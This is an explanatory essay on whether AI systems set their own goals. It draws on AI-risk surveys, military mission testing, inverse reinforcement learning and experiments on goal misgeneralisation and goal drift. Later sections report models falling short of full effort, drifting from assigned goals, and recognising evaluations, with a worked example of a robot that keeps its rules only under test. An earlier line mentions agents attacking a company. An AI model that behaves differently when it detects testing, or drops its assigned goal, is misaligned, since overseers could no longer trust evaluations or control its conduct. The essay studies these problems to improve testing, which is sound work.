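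For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, and showed them their peers' reasoning so that they could revise their ratings. "Dangerous capabilities" and competition between developers had the highest average severity, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. The study mentions AI systems that pursue unintended goals as an emerging risk, but this isn't among the five risks that the panel rated most severe. "Dangerous capabilities" may partly cover it, because that category includes deception and self-proliferation, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failures.

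Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, when panel members named their top three concerns, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. That category includes autonomous weapons, but the study defines it as people deliberately using or misusing AI as a tool. An expert who most fears a weapon that picks its own targets would therefore be counted as worrying about human misuse.

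Opinion surveys on such weapons would face a similar problem, even if they asked a separate question. People might oppose a weapon even if it never chose a goal, because it could mistake a farmer for a soldier or because they think a person should make every decision to kill, however accurate the machine is.

The two largest surveys date from 2024, and opinions may have changed since. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at universities and AI companies, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The concerns they raised most often were concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view, which are largely worries about what people will do.

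The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Most still thought the main risks came from how people might use AI and from its spread through society, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. But about 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a system capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample is small, and self-improvement isn't the same as choosing goals, since a system could improve itself solely to do what people asked.

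### The extinction question

The most quoted figure from AI Impacts comes from a different question, on the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio reports that the median answer in the 2024 wave was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18.3%.

The question doesn't specify a cause, although these answers are often cited as evidence that experts fear rogue machines. A researcher who expects terrorists to use AI to design a virus could give a high probability without worrying about the machine's goals. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey didn't specify a mechanism. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability reveals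 little about uncertainty among researchers and excludes other ways of framing the risk.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four differently worded questions about such outcomes received similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% for most and 10% for one. This reasonably supports using the figure as a measure of how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, but it doesn't show what they think would cause one.

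Other answers in the same survey depended heavily on wording. In 2024, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. Portfolio notes that the authors can't fully explain the 56-year gap, although the different definitions and framings may contribute. Since questions that sound so alike can produce such different answers, it would be unwise to treat "badly set goals" as a substitute for "goals that the machine chose".

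### What the public fears

Public polls often ask about loss of control, and many people say they expect it or worry about it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. In that poll, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would advance beyond human control, and 53% thought the same about AI destroying humanity. At least a tenth of the sample therefore thought loss of control at least somewhat likely without thinking the same about the destruction of humanity.

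This is one of the few polls to separate loss of control from its worst consequence, but it doesn't separate loss of control from a change of goals. The minefield robot would be out of control if it ignored the recall signal in order to finish clearing its assigned lane, even though its top-level goal would still be the officer's. It would also be out of control if it drove off to map the village.

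CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* comes closer to measuring this worry. It reports on an American poll from September 2026 in which most respondents worried that AI models would "act on their own to harm people", although this wasn't the most common worry. "On their own" could mean without supervision, against instructions or for their own purposes, and respondents didn't have to decide which.

Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. In the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. The question didn't distinguish a machine with its own goals from people misusing one. Polling began five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a widely reported warning about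 AI, so some answers may reflect that week's news.

Support for a law is even harder to interpret. In the same month, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely American voters about a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban systems that could surpass human cognition and resist being shut down. Common Dreams reported the result in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Resistance to shutdown suggests a machine with aims of its own, but a voter could also support the bill for the pause or for the ordinary safety rules it included.

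People give less dramatic answers when they choose from a list of everyday harms. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, which O'Donovan and colleagues used for comparison, the most common choices were disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime. Worse customer service came fourth. Someone can think humans are likely to lose control of AI and still be more annoyed by poor customer service. To find out which fear is greater, researchers would need to offer both as options in the same question.

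### Experiments with autonomous robots

An experiment can, in principle, do better than a poll, because researchers can change one feature of a machine and keep the rest the same. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) compared people's reactions to robots presented as autonomous and robots presented as not autonomous. They wrote that earlier research had not tested whether perceived autonomy affects how readily people accept robots. They found, in the words of their subtitle, that autonomous robots "threaten human identity, uniqueness, safety, and resources".

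This supports the idea that autonomy itself makes people uneasy. But the comparison is between autonomous and non-autonomous robots, and a viewer may take "autonomous" to mean that nobody is steering the robot, that it can refuse orders, or that it chooses its own goals. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* has a related problem, because it varies self-generated goals together with other features.

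To test Porter and colleagues' remark, researchers would have to vary these features separately. They could show people four versions of a minefield robot, which either clears the field as ordered or chooses its own task, and works either alone or with an officer watching. If people mainly fear machines that choose their own goals, the robot that chooses its own task should worry them even when the officer is watching. If they mainly fear the lack of supervision, a robot that follows orders but works alone should worry them almost as much as one that chooses its own task.

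Even that design would leave out perception, so the researchers would also need a robot that decides for itself which objects are mines. The possible harm would have to be the same in every version. Otherwise, people might fear the robot that chooses its own task only because its story ended with more deaths.

### Fear and risk

No opinion survey can settle whether the "rightly" in Porter and colleagues' remark is justified. AI researchers disagree too much for their average answer to work as a measurement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of researchers' answers to the extinction question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%.

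Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and also had them choose the most likely cause of such an outcome, a choice it would be useful to give people too. The models' median estimate was 10%, and their estimates varied far less than the researchers' did. Loss of control over AI, an option that included flawed objectives, drifting goals and power-seeking, accounted for 88% of the causes chosen, and malicious use for almost none. But the models' answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published polls of experts, so their agreement may show only that people have written a great deal about this fear.

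Only 4% of researchers named alignment and control as their greatest worry, but that is a poor reason to dismiss the danger. People can see deepfakes for themselves, whereas a system that competently pursues the wrong goal may show few signs of it until late. The surveys give some support to the claim that people often worry about AI's autonomy over goals, since large numbers fear losing control of AI. They give much less support to the claim that this worries people most, at least among researchers, who more often name what other people will do with AI.

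## What mission tests can and cannot show

Testers usually evaluate a machine with a mission test, in which they give it a job in conditions they have chosen and score it by whether the job gets done. This measures the machine itself, while surveys record what people believe about machines. Porter and colleagues think the basic steps of a mission test still apply to autonomous systems, although the usual ways of carrying them out often work less well. How much less depends partly on which decisions the machine makes, and decisions about goals are hard to score.

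### The standard method

Testers begin by listing what people will use the system for. The minefield robot might clear farmland or check a road ahead of troops. The testers then choose outcomes to measure, such as whether the robot finishes by dusk and how many mines it misses, and list the conditions that could affect them, such as slope, wet soil and tall grass. Finally, they pick combinations of these conditions to test, called test points, and use the results to estimate how the robot would do under combinations they didn't test.

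Testers can save a lot of work by estimating results between test points. If the robot finishes on time in 90% of runs on a 5-degree slope and in 70% on a 15-degree slope, they might expect about 80% at 10 degrees. Aircraft testers similarly fly near the edges of the conditions an aircraft should handle and infer that it is safe in between, which they can do because they understand aerodynamics well. The estimate for the robot assumes that slope caused the difference and that its effect changes gradually, and robot testers may have much less reason to believe either.

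Porter and colleagues want such a test to show where a system does well and where it does badly, instead of ending in a single verdict of adequate or inadequate. They want this detail because a commander who knows that the robot struggles in wet soil can keep it out of wet fields.

For a system that makes decisions, they recommend dividing each mission into tasks, listing the decisions in each task and defining which decisions would be appropriate. Some of the conditions that testers vary will change which decision is right, and others will make the right decision harder to reach. For example, a house next to the field changes where the robot should drive, while fog makes the house harder to see.

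Mission tests suit procedural autonomy because testers can score the system by whether it achieves the goal it was given. If a pilot tells an autopilot to hold a certain altitude, testers only have to check whether it does. If a person tells a robot to cross a lane, and the robot has an accurate picture of the ground, whether it gets across will depend on how well it chooses its movements. For a missile that flies at a target a person chose, Porter and colleagues think the traditional measure, the probability of a hit, will probably be enough.

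Such tests can still take a long time. A system that handles a large task one move at a time, without sub-goals, needs testing from start to finish, roughly as extensively as its developers trained it. Executive autonomy helps because testers can examine a goal-setting system in smaller pieces. Once the robot has decided to clear the northern lane, they can test how well it clears a lane, though testing whether it should have chosen that lane is much harder.

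### Four obstacles to scoring goals

One obstacle to testing is that a mission's result depends only weakly on the goal chosen, since a well-chosen lane can end in mud and a badly chosen one can succeed in good weather. Suppose missions that start in the north succeed 55% of the time and those that start in the south succeed 50% of the time. If testers try each plan once, there is a 27.5% chance that only the better plan succeeds and a 22.5% chance that only the worse one does. In the remaining 50% of cases, both succeed or both fail. A single comparison is therefore almost as likely to favor the worse plan as the better one.

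Testers also have no reliable, objective measure of a good goal. When the robot labels an object a mine, they can dig it up and look, but they have no similar way to check its choice of which lane to clear first. One officer might want the lane nearest the village cleared first because people use it, while another might want the easiest lane cleared first so that the robot is sure to achieve something by dusk.

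Early choices also limit later ones. If the robot uses most of its battery in the north in the morning, it may be unable to reach the southern lane in the afternoon, and a sensible afternoon decision will score poorly because of the morning's mistake. Porter and colleagues compare this to American football, where a team gets four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. The choice of play matters a great deal on third down with a long way to go, but the team may be in that position only because it tried risky passes on the first two downs. The earliest choice can matter most and still be the hardest to detect in the result, because so many other decisions follow it.

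Finally, the goals a system didn't pursue may matter as much as the one it chose. A record of the robot clearing the northern lane doesn't show what would have happened if it had started in the south. Testers can repeat the mission and force the robot to start there, but only if they think of that alternative. If the best first step was to ask the villagers where they had seen mines, and neither the robot nor the testers considered it, no run will test it.

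### How many runs it takes

Testers can deal with luck by repeating the mission, but they may need a very large number of runs. Suppose they want to detect the difference between the northern plan's 55% and the southern plan's 50%. They accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level), and they want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power). The usual approximation for the number of runs per plan is

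n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen significance and power. With rates of 0.50 and 0.55, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 runs per plan. If each run takes a day, one robot would need more than eight years for both sets.

Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take only about 385 runs per plan. Tests can therefore quickly reveal a bad choice of goal that ruins most missions, but detecting one that makes each mission slightly worse may take more runs than anyone can carry out.

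Even 1,560 runs per plan only show which of two fixed plans does better on average, but the robot is supposed to choose a plan to suit the field. If starting in the north is better in half of all fields and worse in the other half, the average difference could be zero even though the choice matters in every field. To judge the robot's choices, testers would have to compare the plans within each type of field, which requires still more runs.

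### Measuring progress during the mission

Porter and colleagues propose measuring progress during a mission as well as the final result. Their example is again American football, where a coach can judge each play by yards gained and points scored as well as by who won. A play that gains eight yards was probably useful even if the team loses. These measurements come soon after the choice of play, so fewer later decisions can obscure its effect.

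They also prefer measures that vary continuously to ones that record only success or failure, because continuous measures are more sensitive. For the minefield robot, testers might record how many metres of usable path it has cleared by noon. Suppose this varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 100 metres, and starting in the north adds 30 metres on average. The standardised effect, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation, is then 0.3. The number of runs per plan is

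n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3²

or about 175. One robot could now finish both sets in slightly less than a year.

The reduction in runs depends on how strongly the choice affects the measurement. In the earlier comparison, the five-point difference in success rates was a standardised effect of about 0.1. The effect on the noon measurement is three times as large, so testers need about a ninth as many runs. If starting in the north added only 10 metres by noon, they would again need nearly 1,570 runs per plan.

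Good intermediate measures also take work to find. Porter and colleagues credit part of the success of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to how its developers valued mid-game positions. In 2020, Porter and colleagues knew of no concerted effort in the Department of Defense to develop such measures for military missions. They advised the department to start with a shared process for creating them, because separate programmes would probably produce poor measures that others could not use.

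Yards gained are a useful measure in football because everyone already agrees on what it means to win. Metres cleared by noon are useful only if people have agreed what the robot should achieve and what it mustn't sacrifice in the process. A robot that passes within eight metres of a house to save time will score better than one that keeps to the ten-metre rule. If the robot has replaced the officer's goal with another, such as mapping the village, the measure can show that it is clearing less ground, but not what it is trying to do instead.

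Measures can also stop being useful once developers aim for them, a problem that Porter and colleagues cite as Goodhart's law. They recommend using several measures for each aspect of performance, keeping the exact criteria from developers, and testing in varied places that developers can't use for training. But they also suggest that intermediate measures could help train the system. Developers can't train a system on measures kept secret from them, so testers would probably need one set for training and another for the test.

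### Missions that nobody has fully described

Agreeing on the mission is still a problem. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists requirements among thirteen challenges for testers, and warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test. In one example, engineers want a robot arm to avoid objects while picking up a tool. They might write that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool, but the tool is an object, so the arm can't do both. They could list the objects to avoid, but the list can't include everything that might end up in the workspace. Or they could remove the behaviour from the requirements because it is too vague to test, but then the designer has to guess what they wanted.

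This is especially a problem for limits that a system may set for itself, because people often leave them unstated. If nobody wrote a rule against going near an occupied house, a tester may not mark the robot down for doing so. People also write the requirements before they know the details of the situations the robot will encounter.

The department recognises that reaching the right end state may not be enough, since how a system performs a task can affect allies and bystanders. A mission test can account for this if it separately counts how often a system breaks its limits. If two robots each cleared nine fields out of ten, but one came too close to a building in four of them, a test that recorded only cleared fields would rate them equally.

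None of the guidebook's thirteen specific challenges is devoted to setting goals. Goals appear mainly in its account of the decision loop, in which the robot gathers sensor data ("observe"), interprets the situation ("orient"), selects a course of action ("decide") and carries it out ("act"). At the "decide" stage, the software both sets priorities among goals and chooses between competing courses of action. Porter and colleagues separate these two tasks, which seems more useful here, because a tester who combines them may conclude that "decide" works well when the robot has chosen good actions for a bad goal.

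The Department of Defense asks testers to evaluate every stage because a delay or error at one stage can grow as it passes through the others. Parts that work well separately may therefore fail together. Testers can't tell from the final score alone which stage went wrong. If the robot fails a mission because fog hid a wall, changing how it sets priorities won't help.

### Failures too rare to appear

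Some failures matter even if they almost never happen. Suppose that in a fraction p of its runs, the robot ignores its recall signal to finish a lane. The chance of seeing no such failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If testers see no failures in n runs, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

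With 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%. If the robot never ignored the signal in any of the 3,120 runs used to compare the two plans, the bound would be just under one in a thousand. At that rate, an army with a hundred of these robots, each clearing one field a day, could still have one ignore a recall signal about every ten days.

The best-known example of this calculation is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), which estimated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they were safe. American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to do this. If the cars caused deaths at about the human rate, measuring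 that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without a crash could be useful evidence about the crash rate.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes such large figures, noting that models from RAND (Kalra and Paddock's institution), Mobileye and Volvo all used the Gaussian distribution. Young concludes from an epidemiological analysis of real-world data that a few million miles would typically be enough in the United States, although Sweden would need 1.9 billion because its roads are already so safe. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, because that comes from the formula above, which doesn't use a Gaussian distribution. Ten million miles without a death would only show that the death rate was below about 30 per 100 million miles, more than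 27 times the human rate. Young's smaller number must therefore rely on a different criterion or on assumptions beyond a clean record.

The 3/n rule also relies on assumptions about the runs. Discussing the RAND figures on a mailing list, Thomas (2016) pointed out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* that a comparison with human drivers holds only if driverless cars encounter the same conditions as often as human drivers do. For example, a million sunny miles in Arizona are little evidence of how safely a car drives in snow.

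The runs must also be independent. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, an earlier IDA paper (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), warns that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same ways, possibly at the same time. A hundred copies of the minefield robot crossing the same field aren't a hundred independent trials. If one would ignore the recall signal in tall grass, the others probably would too, and a hundred clean runs on short grass wouldn't reveal this.

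Armed forces already accept some equipment without relying on trials alone to show that it is safe. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of systems containing energetic materials, such as explosives, whose chance of catastrophic failure typically must be below one in a million or one in ten million. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating even the one-in-a-million limit would take three million trials without a failure, so engineers establish it by analysis. Analysis works when they understand what makes the device go off, but it is harder to apply to a robot when nobody understands how it chooses its goals.

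### Conditions that nobody tried

Testers also cannot try every situation. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a situation give about a million possible combinations, thirty give more than a billion, and forty give more than a trillion. The Department of Defense expects real missions to reach billions to trillions of combinations once testers include weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and what the enemy might do. Sparrow and colleagues call this growth the "state-space explosion". They also count what is inside the machine, such as the contents of its memory and the courses of action it could devise. A system that chooses its own sub-goals probably adds to the total, because its behaviour may depend on which sub-goals it chose earlier.

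Testers can rely on a random sample of situations, as pollsters do with people, only if they know how often each situation will occur. Otherwise they can't make the sample representative. Sparrow and colleagues think these frequencies will probably be unknown for autonomous systems, even without an enemy who can deliberately change them.

An example from Porter and colleagues shows how much the frequencies matter. A system goes ahead of troops and reports whether a route is mined. Testers try it on 100 mined routes and 100 clear ones. It correctly identifies 99 of the mined routes and 95 of the clear ones, so it seems to be 97% accurate. But if only one route in ten is mined in the real world, a warning will be right 69% of the time. If one in a hundred is mined, a warning will be right 17% of the time. The system detects mines equally well in both cases, but when more routes are clear, false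 alarms make up a larger share of its warnings.

Analysts can correct for this if they know how common mines are, and can try a range of values if they don't. The same correction is harder to make for goals, because nobody knows how often the robot will face situations where breaking a limit would save time. An enemy who learned that the robot tends to break limits in such situations could also create them deliberately.

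Testers can also vary the right conditions and draw the wrong conclusion. Porter and colleagues describe a self-driving car that learns to find the edge of the road. In many places the ground rises there, because of a kerb, a pavement or a bank of earth. If developers train and test the car only in such places, it may learn to look for rising ground and appear to detect the edge perfectly. It would then drive off a road beside a cliff, where the ground doesn't rise at the edge.

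At the cliff, the car follows the same rule it always followed, but the testers were wrong about what that rule was. Testing it on a thousand more roads with kerbs would have made them more confident without correcting their mistake. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives a similar example of a vehicle that might stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red because it has learned to recognise stop signs by colour alone.

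Testers can make the same mistake about goals. Suppose the robot only prefers flat ground, and the test fields happen to be flattest near the houses. It would always start with the lane nearest the houses, and testers might conclude that it gives priority to protecting residents. This would be a small case of goal misgeneralisation, and testers could not detect it from the mission scores until the robot encountered houses on a hill.

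Design of experiments is a statistical method for choosing test points so that each one provides as much information as possible. Sparrow and colleagues think the possible situations are too numerous and complex for traditional statistical methods like this one to guarantee adequate coverage. The Department of Defense recommended the method in 2025, and considers coverage the most important problem that its statistical methods can address. These positions are compatible, because well-chosen test points can improve coverage without guaranteeing it. The department also accepts that no single method can provide enough evidence.

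It proposes starting with many cheap tests, including simulations that could cover trillions of scenarios, and saving expensive realistic tests for the situations where they would be most informative. When the results differ, testers should look for a flaw in the simulation and fix it. This is sensible, but the cheap tests can cover so many situations only because they simplify them. A simulated minefield with no village next to it can't reveal that the robot would rather map the village. To discover an unwanted goal in simulation, testers have to include whatever the robot might want, which is difficult unless they already suspect the goal.

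### What a pass establishes

Suppose the minefield robot completes 95 of 100 test missions and never ignores a recall signal. If those missions were independent and similar to its later ones, its true success rate is probably between about 89% and 98%, and it probably ignores the signal in no more than about 3% of runs. No argument about the nature of goals could provide these estimates, but they apply to the version tested. For a system that keeps learning in use, the Department of Defense describes test results as only a snapshot.

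A pass also shows that the robot's sub-goals were good enough for these missions, since it would not have succeeded 95 times if it had regularly chosen lanes that made the mission impossible. A better robot might still have finished in half the time. A pass covers only the limits that somebody wrote down and checked.

The test gives the least evidence about the robot's top-level goal. The robot acted as it would if it had the officer's goal, but it would have acted the same way with any other goal that required the same actions in those fields. This hardly matters if the next field is similar, and the test is then a good reason to send the robot. But if the next field is beside a school, and the robot has never had to choose between keeping its distance and finishing on time, the officer has very little evidence about which it will choose.

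## Experiments that infer goals from behaviour

An experimenter could put the minefield robot beside a school with little time left and watch whether it moves closer to the school or misses its deadline. Researchers have run comparable experiments on game-playing agents and, more recently, on language models. These experiments can reveal more about goals than a mission score does, although the same behaviour usually fits many different goals.

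### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

Suppose the robot can be on a road or in a field, and at each step it can stay where it is or move to the other. It always leaves the road and always stays in the field. What is its goal?

For an agent that acts optimally, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out the full set of answers in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning means working backwards from an agent's behaviour to the rewards it might be maximising. Call whatever the agent does in each state action 1. Its behaviour is optimal for every set of rewards R that satisfies, for each alternative action *a*,

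(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P₁ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's own choices, Pₐ holds those under the alternative, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the weight given to future rewards. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the agent's expected total reward from each state onwards. The condition therefore means that the alternative never leads to states with a higher expected total reward.

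For the robot, this reduces to R(field) − R(road) ≥ 0. The field could be worth 1 and the road 0, or the field 0 and the road −1. Both could even be worth 0, because a robot that values nothing has no reason to behave differently.

The numbers also don't show what the robot values about the field, which has mines, soft ground and no vehicles. Three goals that agree about the field can be separated by two further choices:

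| Goal | Busy road or mined field | Closed road with mines, or meadow without | Empty car park, or muddy track with lorries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mines | field | road | no preference |
| Drive on soft ground | field | meadow | track |
| Avoid vehicles | field | no preference | car park |

If the robot picks the closed road and has no consistent preference between the car park and the track, only the first goal in the table fits its choices. But the table lists only goals that somebody thought of, and an unlisted goal such as "Clear mines, except near schools" would produce the same choices.

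Inferring a goal is harder if the agent can make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) treats behaviour as the product of a goal and a way of planning. The robot would make the same movements if it wanted to be in the field and planned well, if it wanted to be on the road but always chose the worst available action, or if it followed a fixed rule and wanted nothing.

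They show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. If simplicity means the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation, the absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. To choose the sensible one, an observer has to add assumptions that can't be inferred from the behaviour. People do this with one another by assuming that a stranger has roughly human wants and makes roughly human mistakes. It is less clear that either assumption holds for a machine.

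Experiments are still useful despite these proofs, because a tester seldom needs to know the robot's complete goal. To find out whether it will stay ten metres from a school, the tester can put it near some schools. The proofs become a problem when someone uses the result to predict what the robot will do in an untested situation.

Observers face a similar limit in measuring autonomy itself. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) proposes estimating a machine's level of autonomy by comparing its actions with a table of human ones. The proposal is theoretical, and even in theory it gives only a minimum level, because observation can't establish the most that a system could do. Setting a sub-goal once shows that a robot can do so, but a robot that never sets one may simply have had no occasion to.

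### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses a simple video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play it. The character starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent practised on many different ones. It received a reward only for getting the coin, which in training was always at the far right.

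The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level, in pursuit of the wrong goal.

During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent would have earned the same reward whether it learned to reach the coin or to reach the end. A standard machine-learning test couldn't have detected the difference, because it uses new levels made in the same way as the old ones. The obstacles would have been new, but the coin would still have been at the end.

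They also trained agents with the coin elsewhere in a small share of the levels, which made the agents much more likely to go for it. This fix was easy once somebody knew to separate the coin from its usual location. The tester whose minefields are all flattest near the houses could likewise add a few houses on hills.

In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it tended to go for the gem. It would be odd to call that a mistake, because the training had not determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

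*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that such gaps are unavoidable. It calls the belief that a trained model satisfies its training objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption", and describes three errors that each make it false. The model may be unable to represent the best solution, the training data are only a sample of the world, and training stops before it finds the best available answer. The second error matters most for goals because it changes what training rewards. Far more rules fit a finite set of examples than are correct, so a model that has only seen insects on leaves may learn to look for leaves.

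This seems right, but it doesn't show how often a system will go wrong or how badly. A model that misidentifies one insect in a million also violates the assumption. The coin experiment also doesn't show that the agent set itself a goal. It may have learned the rule "keep moving right", which in the IDA's terms requires only procedural autonomy. In this experiment, "goal" means whatever best predicts where the agent will go.

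### Language models with an assigned goal

People give language models goals in words, so experimenters can compare a model's behaviour with its instructions. But if the model does poorly, it may have been unable to do better, or it may not have tried.

Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They gave models tasks in a simulated world of blocks, which required gathering information, thinking through combinations and carrying out plans. They also tested the necessary abilities separately, and used the results to predict how well each model would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. Goal-directedness is then, roughly,

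(actual score − score from random actions) / (predicted score − score from random actions)

If the minefield robot's measured abilities should earn it 80 points and random driving earns 20, a robot that gets 50 has a goal-directedness of (50 − 20)/(80 − 20), or one half. Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. Each model's result was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts urging it to try harder made only a moderate difference.

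That is useful evidence that a model can fail to put full effort into a task it is able to do. But a low score doesn't show that the model has a rival goal. A model that measures a block twice when it should have measured it ten times may be pursuing another goal, or it may have learned from its training to give short answers.

To test whether an agent keeps its goal when faced with a rival one, the experimenter has to supply the rival. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave each agent a goal in its standing instructions for a simulated stock-trading job, then exposed it to pressure towards a competing objective. Every model drifted to some extent, but the best performer, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language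 models process) in the hardest setting.

The drift went along with a tendency to copy patterns in the preceding text, which grew stronger as that text got longer. An agent that has spent fifty steps buying one kind of share may buy it again because its record is full of such purchases. An observer would find this hard to distinguish from a new goal, but the fix would be different, because clearing the record might stop the copying but could leave a changed goal in place.

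These models are old by now, and the numbers shouldn't be applied to their successors. Agents on long tasks usually work from *compaction messages*, summaries of their earlier work that replace a record too long to keep. This means an agent can also drift without any change in its values. If the minefield robot's summary includes "clear the field by dusk" but omits the ten-metre rule, the robot may break the rule because it no longer has it.

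### Stated preferences and idle agents

Other experiments give the model no goal and try to discover what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, many times over, and then looked for a set of scores that would account for the choices. In their statistical model, the probability of choosing outcome A over outcome B is

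P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where μ is an outcome's average score, σ is how much that score varies from one occasion to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A averages one point more than B and the square root is also 1, the model should choose A about 84% of the time. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A fits no such scores well.

Utility scores fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Some of the values looked alarming. For example, the scores implied that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued people's lives differently depending on their country.

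These may not be values that would guide an agent. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that language models' answers to survey-style questions can change considerably with the format, including whether the model must choose or may say that it is indifferent. A forced choice produces a stated preference even if the model had none. Consistent answers could also come from the training text, as with Kauk's models, whose agreement about extinction may only reflect what people have written. Mazeika and colleagues did find that larger models' answers to more open questions tended to match their scores, which is slight evidence that the scores reflect values. But those answers are still statements about imaginary outcomes that have no consequences for the model.

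In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) came closer to testing top-level goals by giving agents no task. He ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in a loop that gave them a lasting memory and fed their output back to them. Across 18 runs, the agents showed three patterns. Some carried out projects over many cycles, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and some wrote at length about their own nature. Certain models showed the same pattern in every run.

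The regularity is interesting, but it is difficult to give an agent no task. An agent whose software keeps prompting it to continue has been given something to do, and a model in that position may produce what its training text suggests an unsupervised AI would produce. An agent may also have a default activity without preferring it to other activities. If the officer switches on the minefield robot without giving an order and it starts mapping the village, that doesn't show that it would abandon an order so that it could map. To test that, the experimenter would have to give the robot an order while leaving it able to map the village.

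### When a model recognises the test

All of these experiments assume that a system behaves the same way in the test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this recognition in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human baseline was 0.92.

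Suppose the officer thinks it equally likely that the robot always keeps its ten-metre rule or that it keeps the rule only when it recognises a test. A robot of the second kind breaks the rule in 30% of the runs it takes to be real. If it never recognises a test, its chance of completing twenty independent runs without a violation is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, so twenty clean runs would leave the officer almost certain that the robot always keeps the rule. If it recognises 90% of tests, it breaks the rule in only 3% of test runs, and its chance of twenty clean runs rises to 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. After twenty clean runs, the officer should then still think there is a 35% chance that the robot is of the second kind. If it recognises every test, the runs provide no evidence about which kind of robot it is.

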